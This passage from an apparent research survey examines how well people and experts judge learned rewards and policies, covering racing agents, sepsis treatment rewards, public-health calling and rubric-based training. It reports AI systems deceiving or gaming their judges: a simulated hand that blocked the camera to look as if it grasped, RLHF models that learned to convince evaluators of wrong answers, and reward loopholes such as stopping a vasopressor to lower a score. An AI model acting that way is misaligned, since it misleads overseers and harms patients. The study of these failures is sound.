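The new rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations, but the differences in people's scores were not significant. Trinh and colleagues suggest this may be because the participants had no common standard for the scale. Without one, people who think equally well of a policy may score it differently. White and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the boundaries between ratings to each person separately, but that is impossible when each person scores only six policies.

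The scores are also hard to interpret because the question combined two standards, the reward and the demonstrations. On average, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal under the reward they were supposed to follow, so a policy could fit the reward but contradict some of the demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues conclude that people do not perfectly follow even a reward they have specified themselves. When the reward was the person's own, however, the demonstration may have shown what the person wanted and the reward may have been wrong.

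The study could also have tested directly whether people can recognise a good policy, by comparing their scores with the true shortfall of each final policy. The researchers could calculate that shortfall because they knew each participant's reward. If people judge well, policies with a small shortfall should get high scores. The average score of 4.31 doesn't show whether this happened, because people who give almost every plausible-looking policy a 4 would produce a similar average.

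### Choosing among rewards that a language model wrote

Language models make it easy to produce many candidate rewards, but a person or a program still has to choose among the agents trained on them. *Eureka*, a 2023 system, has a language model write reward code, trains an agent on each version and normally picks the best one with a numerical measure of success. In one trial, a person instead described in words what was wrong with the way a simulated humanoid ran, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people who had not taken part then compared videos of the result and of the original. Fifteen preferred the version revised with human feedback, although it ran more slowly. If all twenty had chosen at random, 15 or more would have preferred that version only about 2% of the time. They were judging how the humanoid moved, whereas the original reward was designed for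 speed, so their preference is evidence that the original task left out style of movement more than that the code was wrong.

*In-Context Preference Learning* (2024) has a person watch videos of agents trained on several generated rewards and pick the best and the worst in each round. A language model then uses those choices to write the next set of rewards. The person doesn't need a numerical measure of success, but has to watch every candidate.

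Ma and colleagues' Gran Turismo system reduces this work by having a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, watch the agents first. The written instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on the five that best fit the earlier preferences. The vision-language model then compared all ten pairs of agents. A person watched only the winner and wrote comments for the next round. Over the four rounds, the person saw four of the twenty trained agents.

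Ma and colleagues checked the vision-language model's choices by asking ten people familiar with the game to compare agents from ten randomly selected rounds. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people judged each pair. The people saw only videos, while the model normally also received the recorded states and actions.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Accuracy implied by a simple model |
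|---|---|---|
| Another person, from video | 78.5% | 88% |
| Vision-language model, from video and data | 74.1% | 82% |
| Vision-language model, from data only | 71.5% | 78% |
| Vision-language model, from video only | 63.0% | 67% |

The last column assumes that every pair has a right answer, all the people are equally accurate, and they err independently. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 78.5% when p is about 88%.

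Ma and colleagues treat the agreement between people as an upper limit for the vision-language model. Under these assumptions, a judge who was always right would exceed that limit, agreeing with a person 88% of the time. The limit would apply if people disagreed only because they had different ideas of good sportsmanship, since no judge could then satisfy everyone. The agreement rates alone can't distinguish errors from differences in taste, but asking the same person about some pairs twice would help here too.

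The table also shows that people got more from the videos than GPT-4.1 did. This matters for Lee and colleagues' 2026 system, which has no human viewer. A vision-language model watches the agents and diagnoses their failures, and GPT-4.1 then scores from video how well the final behaviour follows the instruction. In an early round of the package task, the humanoid delivered the package reliably, but by leaning its torso against the box. Its alignment score rose from 0.30 in that round to 0.68 as the system revised the reward. The early failure is clear from the description, but the size of the improvement depends on scores from GPT-4.1, which was right only about two thirds of the time when it judged the racing game from video under the simple model. It may do better with humanoids and packages, where the differences between clips may be more obvious.

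### What human comments added

Ma and colleagues ran each of three versions of their system ten times. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained on an expert-designed reward. That reward produced GT Sophy, an agent that can beat top human players.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
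|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments with a language model's reduced the number of valid agents from ten to three, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance. The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of a human viewer than for the value of having more candidates.

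The viewer was one of the researchers, though, and wrote comments as well as choosing between clips. Someone who writes that the car keeps hitting its rivals has identified a flaw, which is more useful to a language model than a bare preference for another clip. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary player's comments would have worked as well.

Ma and colleagues added time off the track to the criteria for a valid agent because some agents took illegal shortcuts. An agent that cuts a corner may finish ahead without touching another car, so it would pass a check on placings and collisions alone. Someone watching the race would probably notice the shortcut if the clip included the corner.

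The judges also watched agents early in their training. A full training run of 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on one specialised processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so training all twenty agents would take about 200 days on the same equipment. Ma and colleagues therefore stopped the candidates after 300 epochs, and they acknowledge that these agents had probably not finished learning. This meant the judges were choosing rewards by how quickly agents improved under them, and an exploit that takes longer to discover would not have appeared in the videos. From the second round on, the agents also learned from the previous winner's driving experience, so part of what the judges saw came from an earlier reward.

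Ma and colleagues then asked the system for two new behaviours, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. One run was enough to produce each behaviour, as judged by humans, but the researchers say they can't comment on whether the results were optimal. A viewer can see that a car is drifting but can't tell whether another reward would have made it drift more.

### Good-looking failures

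In these studies, the main risk was that people would reject good rewards or choose the second-best agent. A more serious problem arises when training produces behaviour that looks right to the judge but is wrong. OpenAI described an early case in *Learning from Human Preferences*, its 2017 announcement of a method that trains agents on people's choices between clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. The researchers responded by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

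The people who approved the grasp correctly saw what the clips showed but misjudged what the hand was actually doing. Lang and colleagues analysed this kind of overestimation. The problem was simple to fix once the designers knew about the trick, but nothing in the clips showed that a fix was needed.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect with text. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training on human approval, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by about 18 points for programming problems.

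Such a rise makes approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 27% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the judge starts accepting 50% of the wrong answers, that share rises to about 38%, although the model is no worse. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see it rise from 55% to 65% and conclude that the model had improved.

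The two cases need different remedies. The camera didn't record the distance between the hand and the object, so people watching those clips couldn't have judged it, however carefully they looked. The participants in the language-model study could in principle have found the errors in the text or the code, but they had limited time, so more time or better tools might have helped.

The participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues faced neither problem, because they rated a fixed collection of clips and no agent had been trained to win their approval. In the study by White and colleagues, the agents learned from the participants' answers and kept learning when nobody was watching. The generally good results show that exploits were uncommon in those simulations, where everything that mattered was visible on the screen, but they are weak evidence about tasks in which success can be faked.

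### Changing the question changes the answer

People may judge a clip by its result or by the decisions that led to it. These judgements can differ. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a good result but is usually a bad decision. Algorithms that learn from people's answers have to assume which of the two people are judging.

The difference is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the delivery game from the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point once, and reaching the goal adds 50. A vehicle that starts six moves from the goal can score at most 50 − 6 = 44.

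| Three-move clip | Points in the clip | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a coin and ends seven moves from the goal | −2 | −2 + 43 = 41 | 3 |
| Drives straight and ends three moves from the goal | −3 | −3 + 47 = 44 | 0 |

A clip's partial return is the number of points collected in it, and its regret is how much its moves reduce the best achievable total. Someone will prefer the coin if they judge by partial return and the direct route if they judge by regret.

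Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could move people towards either standard. They first taught everyone the game's rules and scoring. In one experiment, 64 people saw each clip with its partial return, 65 saw each clip with its regret, and 50 saw only the clips. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their choices shifted significantly towards whichever measure they saw. Calculating these numbers requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment tests how easily people can be influenced rather than offering a practical method.

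In a second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it. Each group had ten people, including an untrained group. Training moved people's choices strongly towards those favoured by the quantity they had learned. How well people could calculate the quantity was not significantly related to how closely they followed it, so many may have learned a rough rule, such as "look where the vehicle ends up".

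The third experiment changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small. The paper's text reports a significant effect only for the question about outcomes, while the figure's caption reports one only for the question about decisions. Wording may matter, but with nine people per group, its effect is still uncertain.

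In the training and wording experiments together, the researchers excluded 52 of 109 people from the analysis. They removed anyone who did poorly on a comprehension test, or who ever preferred a clip that ended in a collision with a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, to one that did not. These were fluent English speakers who had just been taught a small game, so the exclusions are evidence about how reliable lay judges are without screening. In the training experiment, the researchers removed nine of 19 people from each of two groups but only one of 11 from the group that learned about regret. This may be chance, or learning about regret may have helped people understand the game. Either way, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the standard they had learned.

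### Correcting a judgement or replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. A clearer question can do this. For example, someone who wants parcels delivered may choose the coin because they think the researchers are asking about points. Mentioning decision-making in the question can correct this misunderstanding, so that their answer reflects what they want. Systems that clarify a person's intent through dialogue rely on the same idea.

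When people are shown a number, however, their choices alone don't show whether they used it to understand the clips or simply followed it. The same is true of the alignment score that practitioners saw.

Training people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes can also make their answers a worse guide to their intent. An algorithm that assumed people judged by partial return learned comparatively poor rewards from people trained to do so. With larger amounts of data, it more often learned a good reward from people trained to judge by regret, even though their answers contradicted its assumption.

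Judging by regret has its own drawback, because a person has to know what the best decision would have been. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their game so that people could easily recognise bad moves but would struggle to find the best ones. A person who doesn't know the best route can still answer the question about decision-making, but the answer will partly reflect their own idea of how to play.

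In all three experiments, researchers taught people a reward and then measured how well their answers recovered it, which made it possible to tell better answers from worse ones. When an owner brings their own intent, neither the owner nor the people who write the questions have a known reward to check the answers against. If a new wording changes the owner's preferences, the researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether they have corrected a misunderstanding or persuaded the owner to apply somebody else's standard.

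## Studies of domain experts as judges

Doctors and health workers usually know what they want from a system before anyone has built it, but they typically describe it to a machine learning practitioner, who writes the reward function.

An expert's intent can get lost when the expert puts it into words, when the practitioner turns the words into numbers, when training turns the numbers into behaviour, and when somebody reports that behaviour back. Suppose a health worker asks for older mothers to get phone calls first. The request doesn't specify where "older" begins or how many calls younger mothers may lose, so the practitioner picks an age and a weight. If younger mothers respond much better to calls, a small weight may barely change who gets called. A chart of calls by age would show that, but it would not show a drop in calls to mothers with little schooling.

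Muslimani and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by simulating their expert.

### A reward for treating sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records how to dose fluids and vasopressors. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorts patients into 750 states and chooses one of 25 treatments for each state, aiming to reduce mortality. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe the work as a bridge between intensive care and machine learning.

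*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a short reward function that gives 100 points if a patient is alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis. A doctor can read it in seconds and see what it omits. For example, it gives the same reward whether a patient survives with permanent kidney failure or recovers fully.

Other consequences are harder for a doctor to see, because they depend on settings outside the reward. A doctor who approved "100 points for survival" would have no reason to ask about the reward for death or the discount rate, but together they can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose death earns 0 and the agent discounts by 0.99 for every four-hour step. A policy that saves 75% of patients, with every case ending after two days, has an expected return of 66.5, while one that saves 95%, with every case ending after six days, has an expected return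 of 66.2. If death earns −100 instead, the first policy's expected return is 44 and the second's is 63. Without discounting, changing the reward for death from 0 to −100 would not affect the ranking.

### Objections to the reward and objections to the data

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment strategies. Such doubts can arise from the data even if the reward is exactly what doctors want, because the software learns from past records and cannot safely test treatments. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was lower when doctors' doses were close to those its own model recommended. This might mean that the recommendations were good, or that the sickest patients needed unusual doses, and changing the reward would not show which explanation is right.

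One objection does concern the reward: survival becomes known only after a long series of decisions, so it is hard to tell which dose helped. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes survival rewards as simpler than the alternatives and less likely to be misspecified, but notes that learning from them takes more data and gives noisier estimates of a policy's value. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, describes a continuing debate about the right reward even where lower mortality is the main clinical goal. The debate is partly about what an agent can learn from. The usual remedy is to add intermediate rewards, but someone then has to check them.

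*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards the agent when a patient's predicted risk of death falls. If the risk goes from f to f′, the reward is

ln(f / (1 − f)) − ln(f′ / (1 − f′)).

The paper uses these log-odds because the predicted probabilities vary over a small range. Suppose a patient with a 20% risk can have one of two treatments, and the predictions are accurate.

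| Treatment | Risk of death afterwards | Average risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% for certain | 10% | 0.81 |
| Uncertain | 2% or 20%, equally likely | 11% | 1.25 |

The stated aim was to reduce mortality, but taken alone, this reward favours the treatment that kills more patients, because log-odds magnify improvements when risk is already very low. A doctor told that the agent is rewarded for lowering the predicted risk of death would probably approve, and would need the calculation to see the problem.

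*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* raises another problem with this reward. The predicted risk depends on how doctors treated the patients in the records. A condition may look safe because doctors usually treat it quickly. The agent would then earn points for bringing a patient into that condition, even if it didn't then give the treatment that made the condition safe.

### Rewards with clinicians' numbers in them

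Many reward functions for sepsis treatment use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score doctors already use to summarise how badly a patient's organs are failing. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it because clinicians can interpret it and because it suits a sequence of treatments better than a final outcome alone does.

Knowing a clinical score well does not prepare doctors to see how an agent could exploit it. In the standard version of SOFA, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets one point for circulation, while a patient on noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, gets at least three. If the reward rises when the score falls, the agent can increase its reward by stopping the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors use the score to describe patients, so they have no reason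 to look for ways to manipulate it. Once somebody notices the loophole, designers can close it by calculating the score differently.

In *medDreamer* (2025), clinicians set the final reward for the patient's outcome and the weights on changes in SOFA and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. One term applies at every step on which the SOFA score stays the same and above zero. To judge its weight, clinicians have to add it up over a hospital stay. With four-hour steps, a weight of −0.1 subtracts 0.6 points a day, or 6 points over ten days. Whether that is a large penalty depends on the size of the reward for survival. The 2026 benchmark removes part of this difficulty by defining its reward per unit of time, so the total does not depend on how often the agent acts.

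*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) takes preferences from clinical narratives instead of asking clinicians for weights. It treats a reward function as an imperfect observation of an underlying objective. Narratives may include things that the SOFA score leaves out, but clinicians write them to document care, so a treatment that nobody questioned may barely be mentioned.

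Clinicians can also judge the AI's recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* presents a tool that lets them explore a patient's history alongside the AI Clinician's advice. This is closer to their ordinary work than reading a formula, but an objection to the advice doesn't show whether the reward is at fault. For example, in the 2022 sepsis study, 10.7% of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after onset, and 14.1% would have received them under the AI Clinician's recommendations. A doctor who thinks 14.1% is too many may have found a flaw in the reward or the data, or may be wrong about the treatment.

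### Turning health workers' requests into rewards

In public health, language models have taken over some of the practitioner's work. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about health. Health workers phone some of them to keep them listening but can't call everyone, so software selects whom to call by estimating how a call would change each mother's chance of being engaged. The original reward function gives one point for every engaged mother, whoever she is.

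Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, built a system that changes these priorities in response to a plain-English request. A language model writes candidate rewards as code, and software trains a policy on each one in simulation. The language model then receives the distribution of engagement across age, income and other groups, picks the candidate that best fits the request, and uses it to guide the next attempt.

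To check the results, Behari and colleagues paired each of 16 requests with a human-specified reward that they treated as its true meaning. They scored each policy as

(R − R<sub>random</sub>) / (R<sub>human</sub> − R<sub>random</sub>),

where R is what the policy earns under the human-specified reward, and the other two terms are what random calling and a policy trained on that reward earn. The original reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempts 0.87 and its revised rewards 0.93. The system therefore came close to reproducing the human translation of each request. ARMMAN helped to keep the requests close to its real priorities, but the scores come from simulation and do not include health workers' opinions of the rewards.

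The human translation is itself open to question. For a request about mothers who have difficulty with technology, it favours mothers who use a husband's or family phone. One reward from the language model also favours mothers who cannot read. A health worker might think this closer to the request, but under the scoring method it would count as a departure from the human translation.

Even when the group is clear, the strength of the priority may not be. In one example, the request was to favour older mothers.

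| Reward | Points for an engaged mother in the oldest group | Points for any other engaged mother | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-specified | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Language model, first attempt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Language model, revised | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

All three rewards favour the oldest mothers, so a health worker who read them could reasonably approve any of them. But under the revised reward, a younger mother gets priority if a call would raise her engagement more than 1.2 times as much as it would raise an older mother's. Revision improved scores on average, but in this example it moved the weights further from the human version.

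Health workers could also question the definition of engagement. A mother counts as engaged if she listens for more than 30 seconds, but the messages last 115 seconds on average. Someone who knows what the messages contain can judge better than a practitioner whether hearing about a quarter of a message is enough.

### Side effects and conflicting requests

Changing who gets calls also affects people the request does not mention. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that a reward written to favour low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated ones, which the person who made the request might not know. They added an instruction to leave other groups' share of engagement alone. With a version of Behari and colleagues' system, unintended shifts barely fell (from 0.302 to 0.276 on the paper's measure), and the favoured groups' gain disappeared. When software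 scored each part of the request separately and then combined the scores, the shifts fell from 0.316 to 0.099 without reducing the favoured groups' gain.

Choosing the combining rule involves a value judgement. Suppose one reward raises engagement by 20% in one favoured group and 2% in another, while a second raises it by 9% in both. The first ranks higher if the rule adds the gains (22 to 18), and the second ranks higher if the rule compares the smallest gains (9 to 2). Verma and colleagues let the user choose the rule, so two health workers could choose differently without either making a mistake.

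Even simple words such as "and" leave a similar choice about how to write the reward function. If the request is to favour low-income and older mothers, the function can give points only to mothers who are both, or give points for each characteristic. An older mother with a high income earns points only under the second version.

### Who checked the match

Later systems rely even more on language models to stand in for experts. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write rewards for ARMMAN's calls. Having people judge which of two rewards better fitted a request would have been expensive, so they used GPT-4o-mini to judge 9,500 pairs. They expect such judgments to be noisy because the judge has to work out what policy each reward would lead to.

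Some of the resulting rewards contain errors that a health worker would probably spot. When asked to favour young and elderly mothers, a model trained by a standard method also gave points for low education and low income. A more cautious training method removed the points for income but kept those for education. When asked to favour midday calls, the model trained by the standard method gave more weight to calls between 10:30 and 12:30 than to calls between 12:30 and 3:00.

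Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, worked with Ethiopia's health ministry and public health institute to decide which health posts to upgrade. In their method, a language model adjusts the plan directly to follow experts' advice, without writing a reward function. But in the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the 20 pieces of "expert" advice, including deliberate contradictions, and the function that scored how well each plan followed that advice.

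| Study | Requests or advice | Test of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Behari and colleagues | 16 requests, prepared with ARMMAN's help | Simulated results under a human-specified reward |
| Verma and colleagues | Standard requests to favour low or high values of age, income or education | Simulated change in engagement for the lowest or highest group |
| Kim and colleagues | 190 requests about whom to favour | Simulated results under a human-designed reward, and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini |
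| Trabelsi and colleagues | 20 pieces of advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro | A scoring function from Gemini 2.5 Pro |

In the Ethiopian experiments, following the advice more closely reduced the number of people within reach of a health post. Trabelsi and colleagues justify this loss on the grounds that human experts bring additional knowledge, but the advice in these experiments came from a language model. Their method guarantees at least 1 − e<sup>−αβ</sup> of the best possible coverage, where α and β limit how far the plan may depart from maximising coverage. This is 63% when both are 1, but zero when α is 0, the setting they used in their main comparison of feedback methods.

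These studies show that language models can turn many requests into policies that score well on a chosen test. They provide much less evidence about whether a health worker would accept the result or notice when it was wrong.

### Scoring rules that experts write

Experts have a more direct role when they write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Developers use rubrics to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each criterion has a weight, which is negative for undesirable features. Another language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and software combines the weights into a reward between 0 and 1.

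Using a rubric resembles marking an exam, so an expert can take part without learning about returns or discounting. *ARISE-RL* (2026) used rubrics written by six experts in travel planning, research and academic writing. Their handbook required each criterion to be a single, independently verifiable claim with an explicit condition for passing. But experts' time is scarce, and in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) language models wrote the medical and scientific rubrics from reference answers.

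A physician who reviews a rubric's criteria one at a time might approve them all and miss that they combine badly. Suppose a patient describes symptoms of a heart attack, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for explaining the likely cause, 3 for asking about medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance earns 10 points, and so does one that meets the other three criteria but never advises emergency care. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general problem with adding up points, since different patterns of success can earn the same reward. Their alternative estimates quality from the whole pattern, assuming that all the criteria indicate the same underlying quality.

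### How often physicians agree

Before using physicians' judgements to validate a reward, researchers need to know how often physicians agree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in HealthBench, a 2025 collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. Each judgement records whether an answer meets one criterion.

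The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two judges. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians agreed in about 78%, which is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Disagreement ranged from 19% on whether answers expressed uncertainty properly to 30% on whether they asked for missing context, and was 26% on emergency referrals.

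Borgohain and Mariathas report that in HealthBench's own evaluation, agreement among physicians was 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and a model was in the same range. These figures are probably lower because the measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" verdicts.

Such disagreement limits what validation against a single physician can show. If physicians differ only through independent errors, as in the simple model of the racing-game judges, each is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with them that often. If they are instead unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%, the overall disagreement rate is the same, but no judge could agree with a randomly chosen physician more than 77.5% of the time. A reward that matches physicians 78% of the time could therefore be as good as possible or have considerable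 room for improvement, depending on how the disagreement is spread across cases.

Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explain 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

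Missing information seems to contribute more to physicians' disagreement than medical uncertainty does. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Better descriptions of each case might reduce disagreement, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

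No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from different values and how much from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at a borderline type of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If inconsistency is the main cause, asking more physicians would help. When three independent judges are each right 87% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If physicians want different things, a majority vote only shows which preference is more common.

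### What an expert's review can catch

*RUBAS* (2026) compared human-revised and machine-written rubrics for safe behaviour on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the revisions mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague. The average gap between GPT-5.1's rubrics and the human revisions (0.115) was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.1's repeated attempts (0.120). That average may understate the value of the revisions, because an agent in training benefits from criteria that are too easy to satisfy but not from those that are too strict.

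Domain experts are well placed to notice that a sepsis reward ignores kidney failure, or that a calling policy favours mothers nobody mentioned. These are errors in what the reward counts, and finding them takes knowledge of the task. Finding the vasopressor loophole also requires asking how an agent could increase its reward without helping the patient. A reinforcement learning practitioner has more reason to ask that question, but may not know that the SOFA score counts vasopressor use. Having the expert and the practitioner review the reward together is therefore more promising than having each approve a separate part.

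Training results cannot replace that review if they are scored on the same criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on expert-curated criteria raised its average score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts outside the training set. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the same prompts were used to choose which of ten saved versions of the model to report. More importantly, a language model scored the answers on the experts' criteria, so if those criteria omitted something, the model's answers could lose it during training while their scores rose.

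## Surveys and audits of rewards that experts had approved

In an audit, someone re-examines rewards that other competent people accepted in their own work, whereas people in an experiment judge a reward for a task that researchers invented, usually in an hour or less. If the auditor finds a clear flaw, at least one expert judgement was wrong, and an artificial task or a short session can't explain the mistake. But auditors usually see only the rewards that the first judges approved, so they don't know how many flawed ones those judges rejected.

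### Published rewards for autonomous driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on training driving agents. They included all 13 papers they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten papers arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for details that the papers left out.

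They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | The reward ranks a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 |
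| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores something people care about | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until agents learned well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
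| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the thirteen papers with shaping were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight said which terms defined the task and which were meant to help learning, and none discussed whether the shaping was safe.

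For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They couldn't do the calculation for one of the ten papers. Seven of the other nine reward functions ranked the crash above staying parked.

A reward can rank crashing above staying parked even if none of its terms looks dangerous. Suppose a car earns a point for every ten metres of progress on a one-kilometre route and loses 20 points for a crash. Crashing halfway then earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while staying parked earns nothing. Raising the penalty to 60 points corrects the ranking, because crashing halfway then earns −10 points.

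The two rewards that passed the preference check failed the check on risk, which uses the same indifference calculation as the example of the safe trip, the parked car and the crash. Knox and colleagues converted the results to kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

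Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these calculations, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Leaving it out can make a reward look better than it is, because discounting shrinks the penalty, which comes late, more than the points for progress, which come early. With the 60-point penalty and a discount factor of 0.99 for every ten metres, crashing halfway is worth about 3 points when discounted to the start of the trip, so the reward would fail the preference check after all.

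### Mistakes and compromises

A large crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent not to move at all, because at first nearly every attempt to drive ends in a crash. The designers of these rewards may therefore have chosen a small penalty to help the agent learn, even if they did not believe that a crash was better than a parked car. More than half of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had changed a reward for a similar reason.

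Knox and colleagues reply that designers can give the agent a better starting policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. The smaller penalties are only a temporary aid, and the final reward sets how much risk is acceptable. This is sound design advice, but it doesn't show what the original designers thought. The audit is strong evidence that the published rewards didn't match ordinary views about driving, but weaker evidence that their designers couldn't tell.

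The absence of catastrophic loopholes suggests that designers notice some flaws. Knox and colleagues think trial and error had probably removed the worst ones, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles to collect points will change the reward. Frequent crashes are also easy to see, but they may result from poor learning rather than a flawed reward. The agents' returns would have helped to distinguish these causes, but only three of the eight closely studied papers with reward shaping reported them.

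Publication adds less assurance than readers might expect, because nine of the ten descriptions were incomplete. A peer reviewer would often have lacked the information needed to calculate the return for a crash.

The nine rewards in the crash comparison come from papers published between 2017 and 2020. They show what researchers accepted then, but not which rewards driving companies use today.

### Software tests that developers had screened

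Judging a driving reward requires a view of how much risk is acceptable. Software tests seem to leave less room for opinion, since a program either passes or fails. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes two sets of tests that the agent can't see. One set comes from the original human fix, and the other checks that existing features still work.

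OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 of these tasks. To take part, the developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the roughly 539 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

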